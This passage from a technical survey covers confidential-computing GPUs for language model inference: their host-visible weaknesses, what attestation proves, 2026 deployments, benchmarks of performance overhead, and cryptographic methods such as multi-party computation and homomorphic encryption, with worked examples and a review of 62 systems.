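Dedicating the GPU to one tenant keeps hostile tenants off the chip, but a small model then leaves some of its capacity unused. A dedicated GPU still does not separate the users of a single language model server, so GIFT-CC adds its own checks.

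### What outsiders could find out

Gu and colleagues tried to figure out from outside how this mostly closed system works. They used one H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. They added logging to NVIDIA's kernel driver, whose source code is public, loaded modified libraries beside the closed parts, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

Outsiders have to guess at even some basic facts about how the GPU works. In a talk, NVIDIA's engineers said that one security processor produces the attestation report, but the patents assign the job to another. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference doesn't affect security.

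The researchers identified six paths data takes between the CPU and GPU, and looked for anything a hostile host could read or change.

| Path | What a hostile host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Driver's calls to the GPU's management processor | Contents are encrypted, but headers are readable; the host could reorder, repeat or drop calls |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents are encrypted, but timing hints at the size of large transfers |
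| Reports of memory faults | Contents are encrypted, but the host can see that a fault occurred |
| Automatic movement of memory between CPU and GPU | Part of the starter command queue is unprotected, though signature checks may stop misuse |
| Orders to wipe memory | The host can read the orders but not change them; it can tamper with the signal that wiping has finished |
| CUDA programs, including weights and users' data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

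None of these weaknesses exposes the text of a prompt or the weights. The attacks on integrity are partly theoretical, since Gu and colleagues describe what a host could alter but do not demonstrate a theft. The last row is the larger concern because it covers the path that carries the prompts and the weights. There, Gu and colleagues could only observe which keys the software requested and infer what it must do with them, so their tests cannot confirm that NVIDIA protects that path correctly.

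Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and evening out the timing. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but NVIDIA does not appear to have responded publicly. They tested drivers from the 550 and 570 series on a single Hopper GPU, so later releases may behave differently. They did not test encrypted NVLink.

### What attestation proves

Attestation lets a customer confirm that a virtual machine loaded particular software and is working with a genuine NVIDIA GPU that is in confidential mode and has approved firmware. That software may still contain a back door or a bug.

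A server with the vLLM bug that mixed up rows in a batch would have passed attestation and still given one user another user's results. The GPU's own report covers firmware, settings and the driver version, and the GPU produces it before any customer's kernel runs, so it provides no evidence about those kernels.

Attestation usually happens at startup, so an attacker who exploits a bug an hour later gets a program that already holds its keys. Customers also have to carry out the check. Confidential GPUs have a developer setting that turns on performance counters, which NVIDIA otherwise disables because they can reveal what a program is doing. In full confidential mode, the GPU runs work only after the user or NVIDIA's software marks it as ready, but in the developer setting it is marked ready from the start. Only attestation would show which mode the GPU is in.

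A match with the reference values shows that the firmware is the version NVIDIA released, but that version may still have flaws. NVIDIA makes the chip, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke, so customers depend on one company for all three. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge its reports.

### Deployments in 2026

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Until 2026 it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, but on June 8 Apple (2026) announced that it would also run on Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of hardware trust for this deployment: NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX on the CPU, and Google's Titan security chip.

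In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple states that it does not rely on confidential computing alone, partly because of side-channel attacks. Confidential computing normally aims to remove the need to trust the host's software, but Apple counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base and wants outsiders to be able to inspect them. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for this purpose.

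Several of Apple's other measures address gaps that attestation leaves:

- Apple promises to publish every program that runs on the service, and its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Outsiders can therefore look for a back door in the code behind an approved hash.
- Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the service, so that nobody can quietly add a tampered machine.
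- For parts that could leak user data, attestation has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. One stolen or faulty vendor key would then not be enough.
- A separate process reads each incoming request first, and the shared inference software restarts often, which limits how long an attacker could stay inside.
- A different confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from anything a user sends.

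These are Apple's descriptions of its own system. In June, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview and release an updated security guide later in the year. Users still have to trust Apple to approve good software, although publication gives researchers a chance to catch bad versions.

Smaller vendors sell the same technology to other companies. In October, Fortanix (2026) announced support for running containers, the packages in which many companies ship software, on confidential CPUs and GPUs. Its software checks that each container is genuine and runs in a protected environment before releasing any keys. Fortanix also reports a survey in which only half of AI leaders could fully verify that their data was protected during inference. Fortanix had an interest in that result because it sells such verification, but the figure suggests that many customers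 do not yet use attestation.

Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on October 21 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them without a virtual machine on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds, while protecting the model and its data. Super Protocol warns that tenants who choose it must build and secure the host operating system and all the software above it themselves. The option therefore suits a laboratory with its own security engineers better than a company that rents a GPU to avoid such work.

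## What confidential GPUs cost in speed

Published figures for how much confidential mode slows language models range from under 1% to about 40%, and a few are higher. Most of the spread comes from software and workload, because the arithmetic hardly slows. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied matrices on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of its ordinary speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by Yang, Sonji and Jog, found that GPU kernels on an H100 took 0.48% longer on average.

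The delays arise when the CPU communicates with the GPU, or one GPU with another. *Confidential LLM Inference* also lists encrypted transfers and slower kernel launches as the main sources of overhead on the H100.

The most detailed Blackwell measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential inference. They ran each test on one server with eight B200 GPUs, once in an ordinary virtual machine and once in a confidential virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode, using the same disks and models. They rebooted the server between runs because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a bad state. An early test without these controls showed a 16% performance loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%.

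### The price of a launch

In confidential mode, each command from the CPU to start a kernel reaches the GPU through a protected channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Encryption accounts for little of the increase. Yang and colleagues traced a launch on the H100 and found extra calls out of the virtual machine, some of which set up the shared memory that carries the command. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also attribute most of the delay on Blackwell to setup before the encryption.

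Twelve microseconds matter because a language model needs many launches for each token. If the GPU has to wait for them, then

$$\text{extra time per step} \approx 12\ \mu\text{s} \times \text{launches per step}$$

Asad and Grunseid tested this on vLLM, running a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200 with eight requests at a time. Each step generates eight tokens, one per request.

1. In ordinary mode, vLLM produced 1,772 tokens per second, so a step took $8 / 1{,}772$ seconds, or 4.5 milliseconds.
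2. A step has about 185 launches, and $185 \times 12$ microseconds is 2.2 milliseconds.
3. In confidential mode, a step should therefore take about 6.7 milliseconds, which gives about 1,190 tokens per second.

Asad and Grunseid measured 1,179. That is a third less throughput, although they report it as a 50% slowdown because each step took 50% longer. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they got the 185 by dividing the measured slowdown by the time each launch adds. They say 185 equals the number of pieces into which vLLM splits a step, but they don't show a separate count.

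The remedy is to launch kernels less often. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of kernels that the CPU can start with a single command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a language model with 181 launches per step. A step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in ordinary mode when the kernels were launched separately, but 1.04 times as long when the whole step was in one graph.

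The same test shows that 12 microseconds is a minimum. With separate launches, confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds per step, or about 20 microseconds per launch. On a virtual machine with all eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch.

vLLM already uses graphs, but it breaks them at every attention layer, which is why so many launches remain. With graphs turned off, its throughput fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second. Serving more requests at once also dilutes the cost, because the number of launches stays the same while each step does more work. If a step takes 15 milliseconds, the extra 2.2 make it 15% longer.

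### A copy that delays the next step

After each step, the server copies the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU. SGLang normally does this in the background while it prepares the next step, so the GPU always has work. In confidential mode the copy blocks the program, so the next step starts late.

Asad and Grunseid measured this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one B200 and an unmodified SGLang. Throughput fell by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 39% with 64, so adding requests did not reduce the loss. The GPU was busy 57% of the time in confidential mode, compared with 74% in ordinary mode. The loss was only about 2% for a model whose design rules out such overlap, because it had none to lose.

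With full graphs and NVIDIA's patch, which moves the copy off the main thread, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% of its speed at up to 32 simultaneous requests, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 256. Across ten other combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst 6.5%. Part of the improvement comes from the larger model, whose longer steps make fixed delays less noticeable. But the patch clearly works too, since in another single-GPU test it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in ordinary mode.

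Yin and Wang dispute that launches cause vLLM's slowdown. They served a 27-billion-parameter model to 128 simultaneous requests on a B300 and lost 26% of throughput in confidential mode. Their profile traced almost the whole slowdown to 1,138 small copies from CPU to GPU, each of which took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. Several changes to the copying code had little effect, but a setting that stops vLLM from overlapping its steps raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, in a comparison where ordinary mode reached 4,522. With overlap off in both modes, confidential mode was only 1% slower, a gap too small to include 2.2 milliseconds of launch delays per step.

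Both accounts may be right for their own settings. Yang and colleagues point out that a CPU can queue launches while the GPU is still running earlier kernels, so slow launches add little delay when kernels are long. Kernels run much longer when a larger model serves 128 requests than when a small model serves eight.

Speculative decoding increases the overhead because drafting and checking tokens adds trips between CPU and GPU. On one Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean measured an overhead of about 70% with speculative decoding, up from 21–26% without it.

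### Traffic between GPUs

Confidential computing also slows communication between GPUs when a model spans several of them, because Blackwell encrypts the NVLink connection. Asad and Grunseid found 10 to 18% less bandwidth, depending on the kind of transfer. Short messages slowed down more, with a small write to another GPU taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell, and nearly the same on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink. They suspect that bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware causes the delay.

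The effect on a model depends on how the operator divides it. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every matrix and computes part of each layer's result. The GPUs must add these parts together before the next layer can begin. On ordinary Blackwell servers, the switches that connect the GPUs can do this addition. In confidential mode, the switches are outside the trusted boundary, so the GPUs send each other more data and do the addition themselves.

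Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on a patched SGLang. It served 32 requests at a time, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs and by about 3% on eight. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, partly because the model uses only 6 billion of its parameters for each token. An operator with eight GPUs who can fit such a model on four therefore has good reason to run two copies instead of spreading one across all eight.

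Verma and Drean saw the same pattern with Kimi K2.6 on unpatched vLLM, but with a much larger slowdown. With a single request, the model ran at 59% of its ordinary speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it ran at 73% on four GPUs and 68% on eight.

### Short replies and long prompts

The speed loss for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs depended heavily on reply length. The last column of this table shows the extra time needed to finish 32 replies, calculated from the measured throughputs.

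| Reply length (tokens) | Ordinary mode (tokens/s) | Confidential mode (tokens/s) | Loss | Extra time for 32 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.8 s |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 1.0 s |
| 2,048 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.9 s |

The first three rows are single runs, which vary by about 2 percentage points. The last row gives medians of five runs, and the loss was 2.8% in a second set of five runs.

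The extra time is almost constant, which fits Asad and Grunseid's explanation. The model processes a whole prompt at once, so at every layer the GPUs exchange results for 1,024 tokens per request, and the speed of the link limits them. When the model generates the reply, they exchange results for one token per request, which takes little time compared with the GPU's reads from its own memory. Confidential mode therefore adds time mostly during prompt processing, and a longer reply spreads that time over more tokens.

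Long prompts need not slow a model much if the replies are long too. With prompts of 32,768 tokens and replies of 2,048, the loss of speed was too small to measure. With replies of only 256 tokens, the same model on four GPUs lost 9% with 4,000-token prompts and 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. That test used tensor parallelism for the attention layers. A 397-billion-parameter model instead lost 11% with the shorter prompts and 2% with the longer ones. Its operator had given each GPU its own requests for the attention step and spread only the experts across GPUs, so the GPUs had no attention results to add up. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but the difference in traffic between GPUs is a plausible cause.

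Training cannot avoid the slowdown this way, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. On eight B200s, a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer per step and a mixture-of-experts model 11% longer. The first model's slowdown rose to 24% with a compact 8-bit number format, which shortens the arithmetic but not the communication. Verma and Drean measured larger throughput losses, 18 to 21% when they retrained all of a model's weights and 30 to 32% when they trained only LoRA adapters. Adapter training does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination.

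### Loading models and moving caches

Confidential mode slows bulk copies between CPU and GPU the most. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB/s on the B300, against 55.5 GB/s in ordinary mode. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s for the B200 in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, without explaining the difference. Adding CPU threads did not speed up their copies, because the encryption for each GPU runs on one CPU core at a time. Yin and Wang reached up to 34 GB/s into the GPU by running several processes, each with its own connection to the GPU.

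Slower transfers between the CPU and GPU hardly matter while the weights and KV cache stay in GPU memory, since only a few kilobytes per token cross the link. But when a server had to bring back 1.1 GiB of saved cache from the CPU for each request, the first token arrived after 935 milliseconds instead of 405. Turning off vLLM's overlap cut the delay to 413 milliseconds.

Loading a model is the other large transfer. The 59 GiB of weights in GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode with vLLM's standard loader. A loader that opened eight connections in advance and copied through all of them took 8.4 seconds. Yin and Wang give no ordinary-mode time for either loader, so the 287 seconds do not show how much confidential mode slows loading. At 11.3 GB/s the weights would transfer in under 6 seconds, so something other than the speed of bulk encryption caused most of the delay.

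Slow loading hurts most when one GPU takes turns serving several models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an H100 swapped among three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It handled 45 to 70% more requests in ordinary mode than in confidential mode. With a deadline of 40 seconds, it finished 70% of requests in time in ordinary mode and 50% in confidential mode. With 80 seconds, it finished more than 90% in both. Once a model was in memory, it ran equally fast in either mode, so the gap came from the swaps. Better loaders might narrow the gap considerably, but the study did not test any.

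### Hopper GPUs and busy services

Studies of Hopper GPUs report some of the highest overhead percentages, partly because of how they calculate them. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) divides the gap in throughput by the confidential figure, the smaller of the two. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues do the same, reporting how much faster ordinary mode was. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a throughput overhead of 62.8% for one request at a time on an H200. A 62.8% drop in throughput would make each token take about 2.7 times as long, but the measured time was only 1.74 times as long, so this paper probably also divides by the confidential figure. The last column below restates each result as a share of ordinary throughput.

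| Study | Setting | Published gap | Share of ordinary throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 17.7% | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 21.1% | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama 3.1 8B, batch of 1 | 62.8% | About 39% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama 3.1 8B, batch of 64 | 35.0% | About 26% |
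| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, swapping three models | 45–70% | 31–41% |

Even the corrected H200 losses are high for a single GPU. The test used a small model, short prompts, 128-token replies and an early 2025 release of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. With a recent release, Verma and Drean found losses as low as 1% on Blackwell. On an H200, they measured losses of 8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

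Blackwell, the newer design, can lose a larger share of its speed than Hopper when running the same software. Verma and Drean attribute this to slower launches and to the switches no longer doing addition. Yin and Wang add that a faster GPU speeds up everything except transfers over the encrypted link. These run at about 10 GB/s on both generations, so they take up a larger share of each step on Blackwell.

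An average loss can also understate the slowdown when a service is nearly full. Wang, Waqas and Smith kept a fixed number of requests in progress on an H100 and raised that number until throughput stopped growing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress in confidential mode, and at 1.01 with 40 in progress in ordinary mode. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 in ordinary mode, because only the confidential system was full. At 40 and 50 requests, the difference in waiting time shrank to about 10%. Wang, Waqas and Smith suggest planning for 15 to 25% more capacity on a similar H100 and then testing with real traffic.

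### Who measured, and what nobody has timed

All the Blackwell figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Confidential.ai and Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, sell confidential inference. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) summarises the work of Yin and Wang and promotes Phala's confidential AI platform. NVIDIA makes the GPUs. The headline claim in its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* is 98% of ordinary performance, but the 14 throughput results for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 average about 96%.

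These companies nevertheless published unflattering results for unpatched software, and they agree that confidential mode barely slows arithmetic but does slow communication. The low slowdown figures need more caution because they depend on settings that the sellers chose and tuned. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once because they had the machine for a limited time. The university groups and Mozilla, whose subsidiary Anonym employs Wang, Waqas and Smith, tested only Hopper GPUs, so an independent check of the 1 to 3% figures for Blackwell would be valuable.

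Several costs that a customer would notice are missing from the benchmarks or covered only in part:

- **Start-up.** Asad and Grunseid did not time how long a confidential virtual machine takes to boot.
- **Attestation.** Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for checking the CPU and GPU together. Their verifier ran on the same server, which removed network delays, and it skipped some checks because the hardware was a pre-production model.
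- **Transfers between machines.** Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much the lack of GPUDirect RDMA slows services that read prompts on one machine and write replies on another.
- **The slowest requests.** Wang, Waqas and Smith report averages and medians, which do not show how long the unluckiest users wait.
- **Direct encryption of the PCIe link.** The Blackwell tests all used the bounce buffer, so none of them timed this faster method.

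## Secure computation: inference on data the server cannot read

A company that uses a confidential GPU still has to trust NVIDIA. Secure computation removes the chip maker from the trusted computing base. Like blinding with one-time random numbers, it gives the server only data that looks random, but it needs no enclave, so users don't need attestation to keep a prompt secret.

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation provably keep data secret if a few stated assumptions hold. Homomorphic encryption relies on a certain mathematical problem being too hard to solve quickly. Multi-party computation relies mainly on the organisations running the servers not pooling their data. Anyone can test the first assumption by trying to solve the problem, whereas outsiders can't read most of the NVIDIA firmware that confidential GPUs depend on.

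### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Multi-party computation splits every secret into shares. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes the version with two servers. To share the number 5 using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits, the user picks a random number, say 62, for the first server and gives 43 to the second, because 62 + 43 = 105. Neither share reveals anything alone, since the other could be any number from 0 to 99. To add two secrets, each server adds its own shares.

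To multiply two secrets, the servers exchange messages and use a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. Each server receives only a share of each number in advance, so neither knows any of the three. For example, the secrets could be $x = 5$ and $y = 7$, and the triple $a = 3$, $b = 4$ and $c = 12$.

1. Each server subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $x$, and its share of $b$ from its share of $y$.
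2. The servers exchange the results and learn that $x - a = 2$ and $y - b = 3$.
3. Since $x = a + 2$ and $y = b + 3$, the product is $xy = c + 2b + 3a + 2 \times 3$. Each server computes this from its own shares, and only one of them adds the final 6.
4. The two results are shares of $12 + 8 + 9 + 6 = 35$.

| Value | First server's share | Second server's share | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
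| $x$ | 62 | 43 | 5 |
| $y$ | 18 | 89 | 7 |
| $a$ | 51 | 52 | 3 |
| $b$ | 70 | 34 | 4 |
| $c$ | 25 | 87 | 12 |
| $x - a$ | 11 | 91 | 2 |
| $y - b$ | 48 | 55 | 3 |
| $xy$ | 24 | 11 | 35 |

The servers see the 2 and the 3 in plaintext but learn nothing about $x$ and $y$ from them, because $a$ and $b$ could be any numbers. As with the random numbers in blinding, the servers can use each triple only once. Someone has to produce the triples before the query arrives, in a step called the offline phase. With a triple made of matrices, the servers can compute a whole matrix product in only one exchange.

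Functions such as softmax are harder, because they involve comparisons, exponentials or division. One method converts each share into shares of its bits and works through the bits, which takes many exchanges. Another, function secret sharing, splits the function into two keys. Each server evaluates its own key, and the two outputs are shares of the answer. Huang and colleagues explain that this takes far fewer exchanges during the query, but the keys take up gigabytes and the servers can use each one only once.

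### Computing on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The user encrypts the prompt, the server computes on the ciphertext, and only the user has the key that decrypts the result. Most language model systems of this kind use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic. CKKS works on long polynomials, but a toy version can use single numbers. Suppose the secret key is 7, the modulus is 1,000,000, and the user multiplies values by 100 to keep two decimal places.

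1. To encrypt 5, the user takes 500 and adds a small random error, say 2. The user also picks a random number, 123,456, and computes $502 - 7 \times 123{,}456$, which leaves 136,310. The ciphertext is the pair (123,456, 136,310).
2. The server multiplies both numbers by a weight of 2.5, stored as 250, and gets (864,000, 77,500).
3. The hidden value now carries the factor of 100 twice. The server divides both numbers by 100, and the modulus too, which leaves (8,640, 775) with a modulus of 10,000.
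4. The user computes $7 \times 8{,}640 + 775 = 61{,}255$, which leaves 1,255, or 12.55. The exact answer is 12.5.

The error protects the key. Without it, anyone who knew the message behind a ciphertext could work out the key with school algebra. With errors and polynomials, finding the key is a form of Learning with Errors, the problem on which the security of CKKS rests. The ArrowCloak paper wrongly claimed that this problem protected its scheme too.

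Each multiplication also increases the error, from 0.02 to 0.05 in this example, and shrinks the modulus. If the server then multiplied by 2, the hidden value would reach 251,000, which no longer fits a modulus of 10,000, and the answer would be lost. Each ciphertext therefore allows a limited number of multiplications in a row, called its depth. After that, the server has to run bootstrapping, a slow procedure that restores the modulus without decrypting the data. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a modulus with 37 levels, each of which allows one multiplication.

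CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server approximates every other function with a polynomial that is accurate over a limited range. For softmax, which turns attention scores into fractions that add up to 1, the server can extend this range by halving the scores, applying softmax, squaring the results and dividing each square by their sum. For example, softmax turns the scores 2 and 0 into 0.88 and 0.12. For the halved scores, 1 and 0, it gives 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring these gives 0.53 and 0.07, and dividing both by their sum gives 0.88 and 0.12. Each round of halving and squaring doubles the range, but the division needs another polynomial. Fan and colleagues needed two rounds in most layers of Llama 3 and five in the last.

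A few internal values in large models are much larger than the rest, and a polynomial that covers them needs many more multiplications. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduce these outliers without retraining the model. They add a few fixed tokens before the prompt and rotate the model's internal coordinates so that one large value becomes many moderate ones.

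### Combining the two methods

Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and multi-party computation, between the user's device and the server, for the rest. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, give the user the secret key and the server the weights. For each layer:

1. The server multiplies the encrypted data by its weights.
2. It subtracts a random matrix $R$ from the encrypted result and sends this to the user's device.
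3. The device decrypts it and gets the true result minus $R$. The device and the server now hold one share each.
4. The two compute softmax or another non-linear step on their shares, then turn the outcome back into a ciphertext.

The device decrypts only masked numbers, so the user doesn't learn the weights or the intermediate values. The design avoids bootstrapping because the device keeps producing fresh ciphertexts. However, the device has to stay online and exchange data with the server throughout the query.

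In tests on BERT and GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues found that EncFormer was 1.3 to 9.8 times as fast as three earlier hybrids. On BERT-base, it was 1.9 and 3.5 times as fast as two systems that used only homomorphic encryption.

### Why a transformer's costs invert

On an ordinary GPU, matrix products take nearly all of a transformer's time, whereas in secure computation the non-linear functions take most of it. A matrix product can contain millions of multiplications, but they run in parallel, so the product can use as little as one level of depth, or one exchange between servers. Softmax, normalisation and activation functions such as GELU need long chains of dependent steps. Even after Fan and colleagues tuned their polynomials, the non-linear functions in the 32 layers of Llama 3 used 1,290 levels, about 40 per layer.

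Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, point out that the most demanding step depends on the method. GELU causes the most traffic in multi-party computation. Under homomorphic encryption, GELU is computed as a short polynomial, and the deepest step is the inverse square root in layer normalisation.

Matrix products can still take longer than non-linear functions. Fan and colleagues first adapted an older packing scheme, THOR, to Llama 3. One layer took 59.2 seconds, of which matrix products took 44.8 and non-linear functions 5.3. Most of the matrix time went to converting weights into a form that the ciphertexts could use. Their own system, Themis, reuses the converted weights and takes about 11 seconds per layer, half of it still on matrix products. Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Terrazzo*, also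 find that matrix multiplication dominates under CKKS, which has no built-in operation for it.

These results are compatible because depth alone does not determine running time. Softmax uses many levels, but the server can pack its deepest part into a few ciphertexts. The matrix products use few levels but require a huge number of ciphertext operations. The inversion is therefore clearest in multi-party computation, where each dependent step requires another exchange of messages.

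### What GPUs speed up, and what the network still sets

GPUs greatly speed up homomorphic encryption because it consists of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Inference via GPU-Accelerated Fully Homomorphic Encryption* reports that encrypted GPT-2 inference ran more than 150 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. Network speed hardly matters because the user sends one set of ciphertexts and receives another.

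In multi-party computation, the servers spend much of their time waiting for each other's messages. Huang and colleagues consider a local network, where a message and its reply take 0.02 milliseconds, and a long-distance network, where they take 70 milliseconds. A protocol with 1,000 exchanges in a row would wait 0.02 seconds on the local network and 70 seconds on the long-distance one, and a faster GPU would not shorten the wait. Huang and colleagues treat the long-distance network as the realistic case. If both servers are in one building and belong to one provider, users have little reason to believe that the servers won't pool their shares.

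Huang and colleagues ran both methods on the same hardware, with image models and versions of BERT of up to 110 million parameters. Function secret sharing gave the fastest answers once the keys were in place, provided bandwidth and storage were plentiful. Generating and delivering the keys still took money and energy. With the bit-by-bit method, processors used power while they waited for messages. Homomorphic encryption needed tens of gigabytes of GPU memory, but the researchers expect it to gain the most from future hardware, because computing power usually improves faster than networks. They calculated network delays instead of measuring them, and estimated the time for homomorphic layers that didn't fit on their GPU.

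Hybrids run into the same limit. In *OptiPrime*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added a commercial accelerator chip to an existing hybrid for image recognition. The chip greatly sped up individual homomorphic operations, but the whole query ran only 1.37 times as fast as before because sending ciphertexts back to the user became the bottleneck. They then redesigned the protocol to send fewer ciphertexts, which made it up to 4.2 times as fast as the old protocol on the same accelerator.

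### An audit of 62 systems

It is hard to tell how fast this field is moving, because each paper uses its own model, network and assumptions. Das and colleagues read 62 papers published between 2022 and 2026 and recorded the conditions behind each result.

| Condition | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Method | 24 multi-party, 17 homomorphic, 19 hybrid, 2 other |
| Attacker | 55 assume that parties follow the protocol but snoop, 4 allow cheating, 3 are unclear |
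| What is secret | 49 protect both the input and the weights |
| Accuracy of the computation | 40 approximate some functions, 14 change the model, 7 are exact |
| What the timing covers | 42 the whole run, 11 only the online phase, 9 something narrower |

They then checked whether the headline results of every possible pair of systems, 1,891 pairs in all, could be fairly compared. A pair had to match on eight points, including the secrets protected, the attacker, the type of model and the network. Of the 395 pairs that tested the same type of workload, 277 also treated the model with the same fidelity. Of those, 58 also matched on the attacker, the secrets protected and the scope of the performance measurements.

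Only one pair of systems, NEXUS and Euston, matched on nearly everything, because Euston rebuilt NEXUS to compare against it. The two still differ on whether the total time includes the user's own preparation.

A strict test could find few comparable pairs simply because papers leave out details. Das and colleagues checked this by counting every missing detail as a match, and the number of comparable pairs rose only to 93. Most of the other pairs conflict on details that the papers do state. Of the 1,891 pairs, 1,422 differ in whom they guard against or how many parties take part, and 999 differ in how faithfully they run the model.

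Claims of progress have the same problem. Better cryptography contributed to the reported speed-up in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only change. Those papers also used a smaller or altered model, used a faster machine, or averaged the running time over a batch of queries. Labelling the causes of a speed-up involves judgement. When a language model labelled the papers without seeing the researchers' labels, its labels matched theirs on the main cause of progress in only 60% of cases, but on the method and the attacker in at least 87%.

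The largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection in the audit grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. It has stayed at 13 billion since, while public models have passed a trillion. FLUTE reached 70 billion parameters but encrypted only part of the computation. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters but used only about 2.8 billion of them per token.

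### What a 70-billion-parameter model would cost

Nobody in the audit had fully protected a model of 70 billion parameters, so Das and colleagues projected the cost from smaller ones. Where a paper reported several model sizes, they fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{cost} \propto P^{\beta}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. For SIGMA, which uses function secret sharing, the key size has $\beta = 0.72$. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters therefore multiplies it by $(70/13)^{0.72}$, or about 3.4, and the 419 GB that SIGMA needs at 13 billion becomes about 1.4 TB.

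| System and conditions | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two servers and a helper, online phase only | 23–38 s | About 115 s | About 384 s |
| PUMA: three servers on a fast local network | 164 s | About 27 min | About 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee: hybrid, on CPUs | 832 s | About 2.3 h | About 13 h |
| NEXUS: homomorphic, average over 32 queries | 52 s | About 7.6 min | About 44 min |
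| NEXUS: one query alone | About 28 min | About 4 h | About 23 h |

All times are for one token. An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds, so the protected versions are roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times slower. The fastest row understates its method's total time because it leaves out the keys. Sending the 1.4 TB of keys would take about 20 minutes at 9.4 gigabits per second, and the servers would need a new set for every pass through the model because keys can't be reused.

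Network traffic also limits speed. BumbleBee would exchange about 18 GB per token, which takes 24 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection however fast the processors are. In a hybrid, the user's device is one of the two parties, so this data has to cross the user's internet connection.

When fitted only to the three smaller models, the SIGMA curve predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's running time to within 7.7%. Several of the other projections start from a single measurement, and the 405-billion-parameter figures are for a model 31 times the size of the largest in the data. They indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

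### Generating text under encryption in 2026

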